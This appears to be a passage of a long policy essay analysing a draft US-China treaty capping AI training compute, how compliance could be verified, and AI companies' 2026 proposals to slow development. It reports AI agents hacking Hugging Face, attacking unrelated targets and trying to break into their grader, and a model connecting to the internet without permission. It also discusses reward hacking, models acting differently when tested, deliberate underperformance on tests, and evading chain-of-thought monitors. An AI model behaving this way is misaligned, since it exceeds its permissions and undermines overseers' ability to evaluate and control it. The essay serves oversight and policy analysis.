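| Further training of a finished model, above 10^23 | Banned |

The main ceiling is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about three times as much compute as this ceiling allows, so it would have been illegal. The lower ceiling on further training is aimed mainly at models that already exist. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Governments cannot take back the published copies, but they could stop anyone from making large improvements to them.

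In the monitored range, a developer would have to give inspectors supervised access to all its code and training data. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. The run could use only techniques on an approved list. Some projects, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, could get permission to exceed the ceiling.

### Sixteen chips

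Nobody can see training operations from outside, so the draft also limits the machines that perform them. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility declared by its government. The limit is based on how long a training run would take. At half their top speed on 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could therefore enter the monitored range without permission, but breaking the ban would be impractically slow. The limit is about 1/47 of the one in the November 2026 American rule on rented chips.

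Governments would have 120 days to find their clusters, move them into declared facilities where necessary and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers. They would update the register every 90 days and ask for approval 14 days before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so a government could not write off chips and then use them elsewhere.

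Finding small clusters would be the hard part. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can easily find a data center with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. For the small clusters, the treaty would depend on sales records, informants and each government's willingness to search its own territory.

### Which clause blocks which route

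The drafters anticipated most of the ways around a cap on compute:

| Way around the cap | Type | Clause that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Spread a run over many small clusters | Substitution | Chips that work together count as one cluster, and governments may not split or rotate chips to avoid the limit |
| Call the run fine-tuning or a search for better settings | Relabelling | "Training run" covers any process that optimizes a model's parameters |
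| Report the operations in a more favorable number format | Relabelling | The higher of two totals counts |
| Train in a country outside the treaty | Relocation | Members may not sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to outsiders |
| Hire a researcher in one country to use chips in another | Relocation | Members may not fund, host, supervise or teach prohibited research |
| Get more capability from each operation | Improvement within the limit | Restrictions on research, the list of approved techniques, and lower ceilings |
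| Hide a data center | Violation | Tracking of chips from the factory, whistleblowers and inspections |

The definitions still do not add up successive rounds of further training, so a developer could plan ten rounds that each stay just below 10^23. Inspectors could stop this by refusing approval, but they would be using their discretion rather than applying a clear rule. The limits also do not cover better prompting, because it does not change a model's parameters.

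### Who can lower the ceilings

The draft sets up a technical body whose director could lower the ceilings, reduce the permitted cluster size or widen the research restrictions immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, approved it. The technical body would also test models from the monitored range to see how much capability a given amount of compute now produces. Changing the limits this way is much faster than amending a treaty or, in California's case, passing a new law. But either country could veto a lasting change, and one whose companies were benefiting from better algorithms would have a reason to.

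The veto does more damage to inspections. A member could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, but the council would have to approve it by consensus. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections on their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes such an inspection much harder to stop. The draft treaty's council is closer to the commission in Laos, where one member could veto a finding.

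The draft relies on two other checks. Both powers would run their own intelligence operations, and any member with credible evidence of a serious breach could take "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centers. It would normally have to try measures such as sanctions first. Members would agree in advance not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. A nuclear power seems very unlikely to keep that promise after missiles had hit its data centers, so the threat is probably more credible against smaller countries than against the two powers that matter most.

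### Checking a cap on compute

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task in two. Inspectors have to confirm that declared data centers are doing what their owners claim, and that nobody is using undeclared ones. They propose six layers of verification that work largely independently, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them:

| Layer | What it would do | State of development |
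|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Keep protected records of what each chip ran | Some features are common, but not secure enough against a state |
| Taps on network links | Compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Needs development, but could fit existing chips |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Check that declared work adds up to the total a site could have done | Needs development |
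| Whistleblower programs | Give staff a safe way to report violations | Ready |
| Interviews with staff | Look for contradictions between accounts | Ready, but some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Find hidden sites and projects | Already in use |

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, survey many of the same tools and conclude that most need years of research. The main exception is physical access, since inspectors could start counting chips in known data centers and installing cameras right away. They would track chips from the factory onward, because few companies make them and a hidden data center may be hard to spot.

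Chips could eventually report their own locations. A server sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds must be within 750 kilometers of the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, but a smuggler who extracted the key could put it in another device near the server and take the chip anywhere.

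Another method is to slow the links between groups of chips. When several groups train one model together, they must exchange corrections to its parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, that is 200 gigabytes per exchange. Over a link that carries one megabyte per second, each exchange would take more than two days, and training requires thousands of exchanges. The same link could carry about 250,000 tokens of text per second to users. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow ones outside, and think this needs only minor changes to existing technology. But a single group of 128 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in about three months without an outside link, so a ceiling of 10^24 would require smaller groups or additional checks.

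Inspectors could also ask for a log of everything the chips did and rerun random samples to see whether the results match. The low ceiling makes this harder too. In 90 days, 10,000 H100s at half speed perform about 7.7 × 10^25 operations, or 77 times the ceiling. An owner could hide a banned run in 1.3% of the log. If rerunning a false entry always exposes it, then

chance of catching the owner = 1 − (1 − 0.013)^n

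where n is the number of samples. Inspectors would need about 230 samples for a 95% chance. They would also need a computer that both sides trusted with the owner's code and data, and sensors to show that supposedly idle chips were really idle.

Time is a more serious problem, because those 10,000 chips could reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations in 28 hours. Baker and colleagues designed their layers to oversee thousands of chips running for several months, and even 2,000 H100s would perform ten times that many operations in two months. The methods therefore suit a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 better than the draft's.

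Companies have begun to build some of these tools. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) describes Lucid Computing, whose software reports whether a chip is training a model or running one, and Amodo Design, which reruns parts of a data center's work. Neither method can detect training in a data center that inspectors do not know about, so governments would still depend on informants, interviews and spies to find it.

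### Why the cap also needs limits on research

A cap on compute makes better algorithms more valuable. A company at the cap can improve its models only by getting more out of each operation, so it has a reason to shift money from chips to researchers. It also has plenty of chips for experiments, because the cap applies to each training run rather than to the company's total compute.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. Some later estimates put the rate twice as high. Even at the slower rate, a model trained at the ceiling five years from now would match one trained today with 243 times as much compute, or 2.4 × 10^26 operations. Sixteen unmonitored chips could then produce such a model in two years.

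The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on ways to spread a training run across distant sites. Applied research, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. The technical body would decide which restricted projects could continue under monitoring and which must stop.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with restrictions on AI research. Many focus on people more than chips, because early research needs little hardware. The paper cites a finding that developers could have produced about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100s, half the size of the largest cluster the draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

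Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a big cluster to test them. If nearly all big clusters are monitored, inspectors can compare the code that runs there with known methods. A group that had secretly found a better algorithm would risk exposing it by running it on one of these clusters.

The number of people who can advance the frontier is also small, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors could interview them, place auditors in their companies and reward informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut work on it to 1–10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative.

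These methods work less well if AI systems do the research. A model needs no salary and does not resign in protest, and anyone with its weights and some hidden chips can run many copies. Scher therefore suggests rules to keep new models from becoming good at AI research. In one example, computer code could make up no more than 5% of a model's training data, and the finished model would have to score below a set level on tests of AI research.

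The 5% rule is a form-based limit, and developers could raise the amount of code it allows by adding other text. A model with 10 billion parameters could train on almost 17 trillion tokens without passing the treaty's ceiling, and more than 800 billion of those tokens could be code. The limit on test scores is closer to a capability-based limit, but a developer could train a model to do badly on the test. Testers could try to bring out hidden abilities by training the model further, but as Scher acknowledges, nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

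Treaties that cap computing power may also come too late. In 2025 the drafters thought that existing models could not do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence, so they let people keep using them. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues now describe AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development. A treaty signed today would have to monitor what finished models are doing as well as what developers are training, which the drafters expected to be much harder and more intrusive.

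### Every check reveals something else

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, doubts that better monitoring technology would be enough to make an agreement acceptable. As Coe and Vaynman argued about weapons, an inspector who can confirm compliance may also learn how to win a war. Daley thinks that AI turns this trade-off into a loop:

1. To confirm that a run stayed below a limit, inspectors ask about the chips, their links and the work they did.
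2. The same information shows how quickly a country can mobilize computing power, which sites do military work and how its best laboratory trains models.
3. The inspected country therefore releases less, which leaves more doubt about compliance.
4. Opponents of the agreement in the other country cite this doubt and demand stricter checks, which would reveal even more.

Better AI speeds up the loop, because it can extract secrets from data that looked harmless when inspectors collected it. For example, it might combine a series of brief compliance reports with power use and job advertisements to work out when a company will finish its next model.

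Daley's main remedy is "filterability", meaning that monitoring systems should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. Daley concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state. The draft treaty does nearly the opposite by requiring its technical body to give the United States and China everything it learned. That might satisfy each government about the other's compliance, but it would also give each one detailed knowledge of its rival's AI industry. The draft does allow less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites such as military data centers. This protects secrets, but a government would be most likely to hide a banned training run at those sites.

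Daley's own example is a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it, but could train models as large as they liked. Since the agreement would only need to warn each side of what the other was doing, not stop dangerous models, its threshold could be much higher. The 10,000 chips that could break the draft treaty's ceiling in 28 hours would need almost four months to reach a threshold of 10^26 operations, which gives monitors time to notice an undeclared run before it ends.

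This bargain works only if both sides believe that a small lead will not last. If the leading country expects a lead of a few months to become permanent, a warning only helps its rival. The United States is ahead, so it would have less reason to sign than China. A warning also would not make anyone stop, so the agreement would do little to address fears of superintelligence itself.

Even perfect sensors would not settle how much doubt is acceptable. Opponents of a complete nuclear test ban correctly pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but they assumed the conditions that made this easiest. Daley expects similar arguments about hidden training runs. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, also warns against planning verification around the worst case, and urges experts to do the technical work before a political opening appears.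 An international group of scientists spent two decades on such work for the test ban, but an AI agreement would need results much sooner.

### Can anyone count AI?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject even modest agreements in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy. They argue that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, while AI is a general-purpose capability. The same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no difference in the inventory.

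This is a good argument against limits on how people use AI. It is weaker against a cap on training, because a large run needs thousands of chips, which inspectors can count whatever the model later writes. The alternative that Dodge and Hochberg prefer also depends on this need for chips. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips and chip-making tools, which is possible only because so few companies make them. But they could reply that export controls, unlike a treaty, do not require China to open its data centers to inspectors.

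They also argue that China would cheat while American authorities enforced the treaty at home, and that China wants an agreement because it is behind. IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* answers such skepticism by arguing that many people once doubted nuclear verification too. New START's inspectors saw only part of each arsenal, and even that took decades of negotiation. The article argues that the main obstacle is a lack of political will, and that governments could begin by testing only the models most likely to be dangerous.

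That reply shows that partial verification can be useful, but it does not address the difference between the American and Chinese political systems. The checks available now depend heavily on people willing to talk. The draft treaty forbids retaliation against whistleblowers and offers them asylum, but an engineer at a secret Chinese laboratory would still take a much greater risk by talking than one in California. Until the technical methods mature, the United States would probably be easier to monitor than China.

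### How such a treaty would end

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks when governments should relax a cap on compute. None of the earlier treaties Finke surveyed, including the Washington naval treaty and START, sets conditions for ending once it has achieved its goal. Most of their exit clauses deal with countries that want to leave early.

Finke looks for a condition for lifting the cap that reflects the actual risk, is easy to verify and leaves governments enough freedom that they will sign. These aims conflict. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it doesn't reflect the risk, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race. Progress in safety research is a better guide, but governments might disagree about whether it was enough. A period without AI accidents sounds objective, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident.

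Finke proposes postponing the choice. The cap would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for raising it. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. But Finke assumes no limits on research, so five years of better algorithms could undo most of the cap's effect before the members reached an agreement.

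The proposals also differ on how a country could leave:

| Agreement | Duration | Notice to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Washington naval treaty (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | 2 years |
| START (1991) | 15 years, then possible extensions | 6 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Unlimited | 90 days |
| Finke's proposal | 5 years, with a possible 2-year extension | 4 months |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | Unlimited | 12 months |

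Finke chose a four-month notice period for leaving the agreement because the fastest construction of a leading AI data center so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members could leave in time to stay ahead. A longer period might tempt them to break the agreement instead.

The draft treaty makes leaving much harder. During the 12 months, a departing country would have to disable all its large clusters and chip-making equipment or place them under the council's control. Afterward, other members could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. A government that left because it felt threatened would be unlikely to give up those machines first. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and continued its weapons program despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which the United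 States and China install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. Each government would then have to trust its main rival not to use the switch in an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan.

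## Proposals to slow AI companies: which quantity to limit

A treaty that caps training would need the United States and China to agree first. In the autumn of 2026, the companies that build the most advanced models began proposing limits that could take effect sooner, as industry standards or as American law.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, opened the debate on September 12 with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI. This is the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with less and less human involvement. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The software blog Tech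 Trenches reports that METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI.

Amodei's other reason was that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian states. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind backed a slowdown the same day, according to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026).

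To slow down together, companies need something to limit. The main candidates differ a good deal:

| Limit | What it measures | Who could check it | How a company could meet it in form only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | How badly a model predicts text before later training | Evaluators who can run the model inside the company | Rely on later training, or make the score look worse |
| Share of compute | How much computing goes into making models more capable | Auditors who can read the company's logs | Log the work under another heading, or do it on someone else's chips |
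| Waiting period | Days before a new model helps to build its successor | Evaluators or auditors who can see which model did which job | Call the work safety research |
| Capability threshold | Results of tests on the trained model | A government agency or licensed testers | Have a weaker version tested |
| Ban on superintelligence | Whether a system has forbidden abilities | A regulator | Build a system that narrowly misses the definition |

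None of these is a cap on the compute used in a single training run. Kaplan's disclosure about how little compute most recent Claude models needed is a good reason to limit something else.

### Pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit on pretraining loss on November 22, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. To measure it, a company gives the model text that it has not seen in training and asks it to predict each token in turn:

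loss = average of −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect prediction has a loss of zero. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, the number e raised to the power of the loss, so Pachocki's "log-perplexity" is simply the loss.

He argues that surprising new abilities appear as the loss falls, and that nobody could have said beforehand which ability would appear at which level. The last column of this table converts his figures into the typical probability of the right token, assuming natural logarithms:

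| Loss | What OpenAI's models could do | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Hold a fluent conversation | 37% |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | Make good use of step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| 0.76 | Produce groundbreaking results in mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68–0.70 | Unknown, but Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" | about 50% |

Under his plan, developers would agree on a level of loss and promise not to go below it until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Then they would set the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

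Loss has advantages as a measure. It summarizes a wide range of abilities in one number, and it has stayed useful while one benchmark after another became too easy. A company also knows a model's loss before it begins the later training that turns the model from a text predictor into an agent.

The companies would have to act quickly because loss is now falling faster. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached a loss of 0.732 by November. At the recent pace, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after that and 0.68 four months after that same point. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki suggested neither a first limit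 nor a date.

### Comparing one company with another

Anthropic's latest internal model has a loss of 0.225, but this does not show that it is far ahead of OpenAI's, because the companies divide text into tokens differently and use different test text, which in OpenAI's case comes from its own code. Suppose two companies' models predict a page equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one company splits the page into 250 tokens and the other into 200 longer ones, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. A rule against losses below 0.9 would stop only the first company.

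The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that even OpenAI's own chart may not correct for a change in how the company splits text into tokens. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, and a shared test text would solve most of the rest of the problem. Companies would have little reason to train on the shared text, the usual worry with such tests, because a model that had memorized it would hit the limit sooner. They would be more tempted to keep similar text out of pretraining and add it later.

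### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The most serious is that the measurement comes before reinforcement learning, so nothing a model learns in that stage can change its score. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

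| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had the same loss, 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), Faisal reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss indicates the least a model can do but not the most.

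Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily make their loss look worse than it is. For example, they could change how they end a pretraining run or train the model partly on a different objective. Customers never see the pretraining loss, so a bad figure doesn't hurt the company. To get a bad score on tests of the finished model, though, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie.

His last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase high scores. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, the smallest scored worse for misbehavior than the largest (3.19 versus 2.67, where lower is better). This is weak evidence because it comes from one family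 of models, and the largest was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, as Kaplan acknowledges.

Models with a lower loss also pose a risk because they can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought became somewhat harder to follow. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models improve too.

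Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than their exchange suggests. Pachocki had himself listed as a weakness that perplexity does not capture the effects of later training, and he proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score after training, tests of whether a model can escape monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. He is probably right that loss should not be the only limit. But the capability score is available only after a company has done the training that a limit might have prevented.

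Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, discusses another of Anthropic's points, that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods. They might then go far past the old limit as soon as it was raised. A cap on loss would not slow this kind of improvement within the limit.

### The share of compute

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable. In their example, a company with no limit devotes 66% of its compute to this and about a fifth to customers. Under the limit, the first share falls to 20% and the customers' share rises to 51%.

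A company would go through four steps:

1. It logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the person or account responsible and, for research, the code and data.
2. It converts different chips to a common unit, sorts the jobs by purpose and estimates how much capacity stood idle.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 projects from the category that does not count as capabilities work.
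4. An outside auditor checks the result.

Dean and Larsen count any work that improves both safety and capabilities as capabilities work, even if the motive is good. Their rule depends only on the work's effects, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention exempts chemicals intended for permitted purposes. They admit that they cannot define capabilities work precisely and that there are many borderline cases.

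A company could exploit those cases by describing capabilities research as something else or by doing it on computers that the accounts don't cover. Neither requires an outright lie, so they want the company to state explicitly that it does neither. The company might also hide research in customer traffic, because some customers pay for a service that keeps no record of their conversations, which leaves an auditor nothing to check.

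The sample of 30 projects is a better check than it may appear. If a company has put a tenth of the sampled category's compute under the wrong heading, and the sampling is in proportion to compute, then

chance that at least one misplaced project appears = 1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

although the reader still has to recognize it from the description. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. With additional auditing they think the error could stay around 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reports 20% might really be using 26%, almost a third more than it admits.

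A bigger weakness is that the rule limits the share of compute a company uses for capabilities work, not the amount. If a company cut that share from 66% to 20% but doubled its total compute every year, it would be back to the original amount after 21 months. Better algorithms would shorten this time. The company would also be serving more customers in the meantime, which would give it more money for chips.

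### Waiting periods

In a second essay on November 30, Amodei proposed a different limit, a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. An agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is already trying a shorter version. After it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei admits that this is far less than he wants the law to require, according to the Spanish-language site Diario TI.

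The effect depends on how much the new model speeds up research. While the company waits, its researchers can carry on with the old model, so

delay = waiting period × (1 − 1 ÷ s)

where s is how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. This assumes that building the next model takes longer than the waiting period.

| Research with the new model | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
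|---|---|---|---|
| 10% faster | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The waiting rule slows companies only a little while AI is a modest help to research, and slows them most when self-improvement is strongest. It also limits a chain of models that each build the next to about six models a year with a 60-day wait, or 26 with Anthropic's 14-day wait. This is an advantage over a limit on the compute share, which stays the same when AI research speeds up sharply.

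Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI still thinks the proposed periods are much too short. He told TechCrunch, as quoted in Common Dreams, that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today".

During the wait, companies could use the model for work on safety and security. This exemption is reasonable, because the strongest model may be the best tool for finding its own faults, and a ban on all use would waste the time the rule is meant to provide. But much safety work also makes models more useful. If a new model finds the faulty rewards in a company's training environments, the next model will probably be both better behaved and more capable. Dean and Larsen would count this as capabilities work, while Anthropic's rule lets the company decide how to classify it.

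The start of the 14 days is uncertain too. They run from the end of training, but a company could keep training a model and use an unfinished version in the meantime. The proposed law would apply only to models that are much more capable, so a company might also improve its models in steps too small to count.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check any of this. The company does not say that anyone logs which jobs use the new model. Outsiders also cannot check its decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because they saw neither the original date nor the plan behind it. Small-scale research continues during the delay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic moved the date, because the delay also appears in Anthropic's prospectus, where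 a false statement carries legal risk.

This problem looks fixable. Dean and Larsen propose logs that would record which model handled each request and which research jobs it started, and suggest using the same system to verify waiting periods. An evaluator with an employee's access could read those records. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised such access, but Zvi writes that evaluators are not getting all of it, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. A company and its inspectors face the same trade-off that Coe and Vaynman described between states.

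### Capability thresholds

In the same essay, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. An agency would set the thresholds and could block the training or deployment of a model that passed one without matching improvements in safety. Amodei does not propose specific values. This approach comes closest to limiting what people fear, and it would cover a dangerous model even if little compute went into it.

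The agency would need accurate tests. METR estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human programmer. According to Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remaining tasks could show the limit of its ability. If the law had set a threshold at 24 hours, this result would not have shown whether the model was above or below it. The title of a November METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure, which suggests that the problem persists.

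Results also depend on how much a model may write before it answers. On December 5 METR suggested that models differ in how well they use extra output, which might explain why the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen so fast without a similar jump in their capability scores. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) stresses that this is only a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, a model could be below a threshold when allowed little output and above it when allowed more, and the agency would have to choose how much to allow.

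Capability scores are also hard to compare across companies. Anthropic's version of the index uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to a summary titled *Epoch AI*. An agency would have to run its own tests and keep them secret.

A model may also behave differently, and not necessarily better, when it recognizes a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about a test's purpose respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in practice, so the tests were useful for ranking them. But a ranking is not enough for a threshold. If the agency doesn't know whether a model's score is too high or too low, it cannot simply add a safety margin in one direction.

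A company could also submit a model with weaker tools or instructions than its own staff use. The embedded evaluators would be the best defense because they could see what the model does in daily work.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project reject the whole approach. They argue that nobody can reliably tell what dangers a model might pose, so approving models one at a time could let companies continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval", as quoted in Common Dreams. This is a strong objection to using tests to clear a model, but a weaker one to using them to stop a model, because a model that does something dangerous in a test has shown that it can.

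### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. It would also pause advanced AI development, rather than manage its pace, until comprehensive federal rules exist. Common Dreams reports that Sanders compared AI development to driving toward a cliff, where the driver has to brake and not merely slow down.

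Of the five limits, this one restricts capability most explicitly. Its definition is also the hardest to apply because, as Infobae points out, there is no agreed test for superintelligence. OpenAI's leaders ran into the same difficulty on November 30, when they called for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people but didn't specify a number, a date or anyone to judge compliance.

The bill partly avoids this problem by also banning systems with listed "precursor" traits, according to the magazine Reason (November 2026). A regulator could then act before anyone had built a superintelligence. Reason argues that the ban would criminalize AI that already exists. This may be true, but Sanders would hardly consider it a decisive objection, because he thinks current development is already too dangerous.

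A list of traits has the same weakness as the chemical schedules, which missed the nerve agent that poisoned Navalny. Developers could build an equally dangerous system that lacks a listed trait, or divide the abilities among several systems that work together. The general ban on superintelligence would still apply, as the general purpose criterion does for chemicals. But the chemical ban is easier to apply because an attack shows what the poison was for, and waiting for such proof with superintelligence would defeat the purpose of the ban. The pause might therefore do more than either definition, if Congress could say clearly which development it covers.

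Reason reports that Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Amodei also opposes fully automated self-improvement, so the dispute would be over how much human involvement is enough.

### Who gains from a slowdown

As Infobae sums up the suspicion about the companies' motives, a company loses customers if it slows down alone but not if the companies slow down together. OpenAI has said that it lost ground in September, when it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after one of them connected to the internet without permission. It also has to pay for its computing contracts, four of which total about $710 billion, roughly 14 times its reported yearly revenue. The shift from research to paying customers in Dean and Larsen's example might suit such a company very well.

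But this is weak evidence about whether the companies are sincere, because a company that really feared its own technology would also want the same rule to bind its rivals. Their requests to legislators are better evidence, and here Anthropic's critics have a good case. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill that the company was promoting in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The draft would also have overridden some state rules. Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that federal law should be a minimum and that states should be free to go further.

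Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with much of the essay but expects Anthropic to keep opposing strong legislation. He suggests testing this by writing the bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether the company supports it.

A law also has a legal advantage over a voluntary agreement among companies. Six days after the first essay, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had agreed to hold back improvements to their products. Amodei had already warned that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

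### The lead over China

All these limits would apply to American companies, while Chinese ones could carry on. Amodei accepts that this restricts how far democracies can slow down. He estimates that the American lead is sometimes 6 to 12 months.

ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down a lot without losing its lead. Chinese developers learn much from American models, so delaying those models would slow Chinese progress too. Each step in capability also takes several times more compute than the last, so giving up part of the compute loses less ground than one might expect. If a step takes ten times the compute, for example, a cut from 66% to 20% loses only about half a step. That is reassuring about China, but it also means that the cut would slow AI less than its supporters hope.

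Holding back public releases would leave Chinese companies with less to copy, and ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the American lead or even widen it. A waiting period on internal use alone would not have that effect, because an American company could still sell its new model from the first day. Chinese developers could then start learning from the model's answers while the company's own researchers were still waiting to use it.

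A separate question is how much of its lead the United States would be willing to give up. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the country needed to be before it could slow down. Several had said that stricter export controls would make them more comfortable with pacing, but none had a clear answer. Qian concludes that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", which would mean it is always too early to start.
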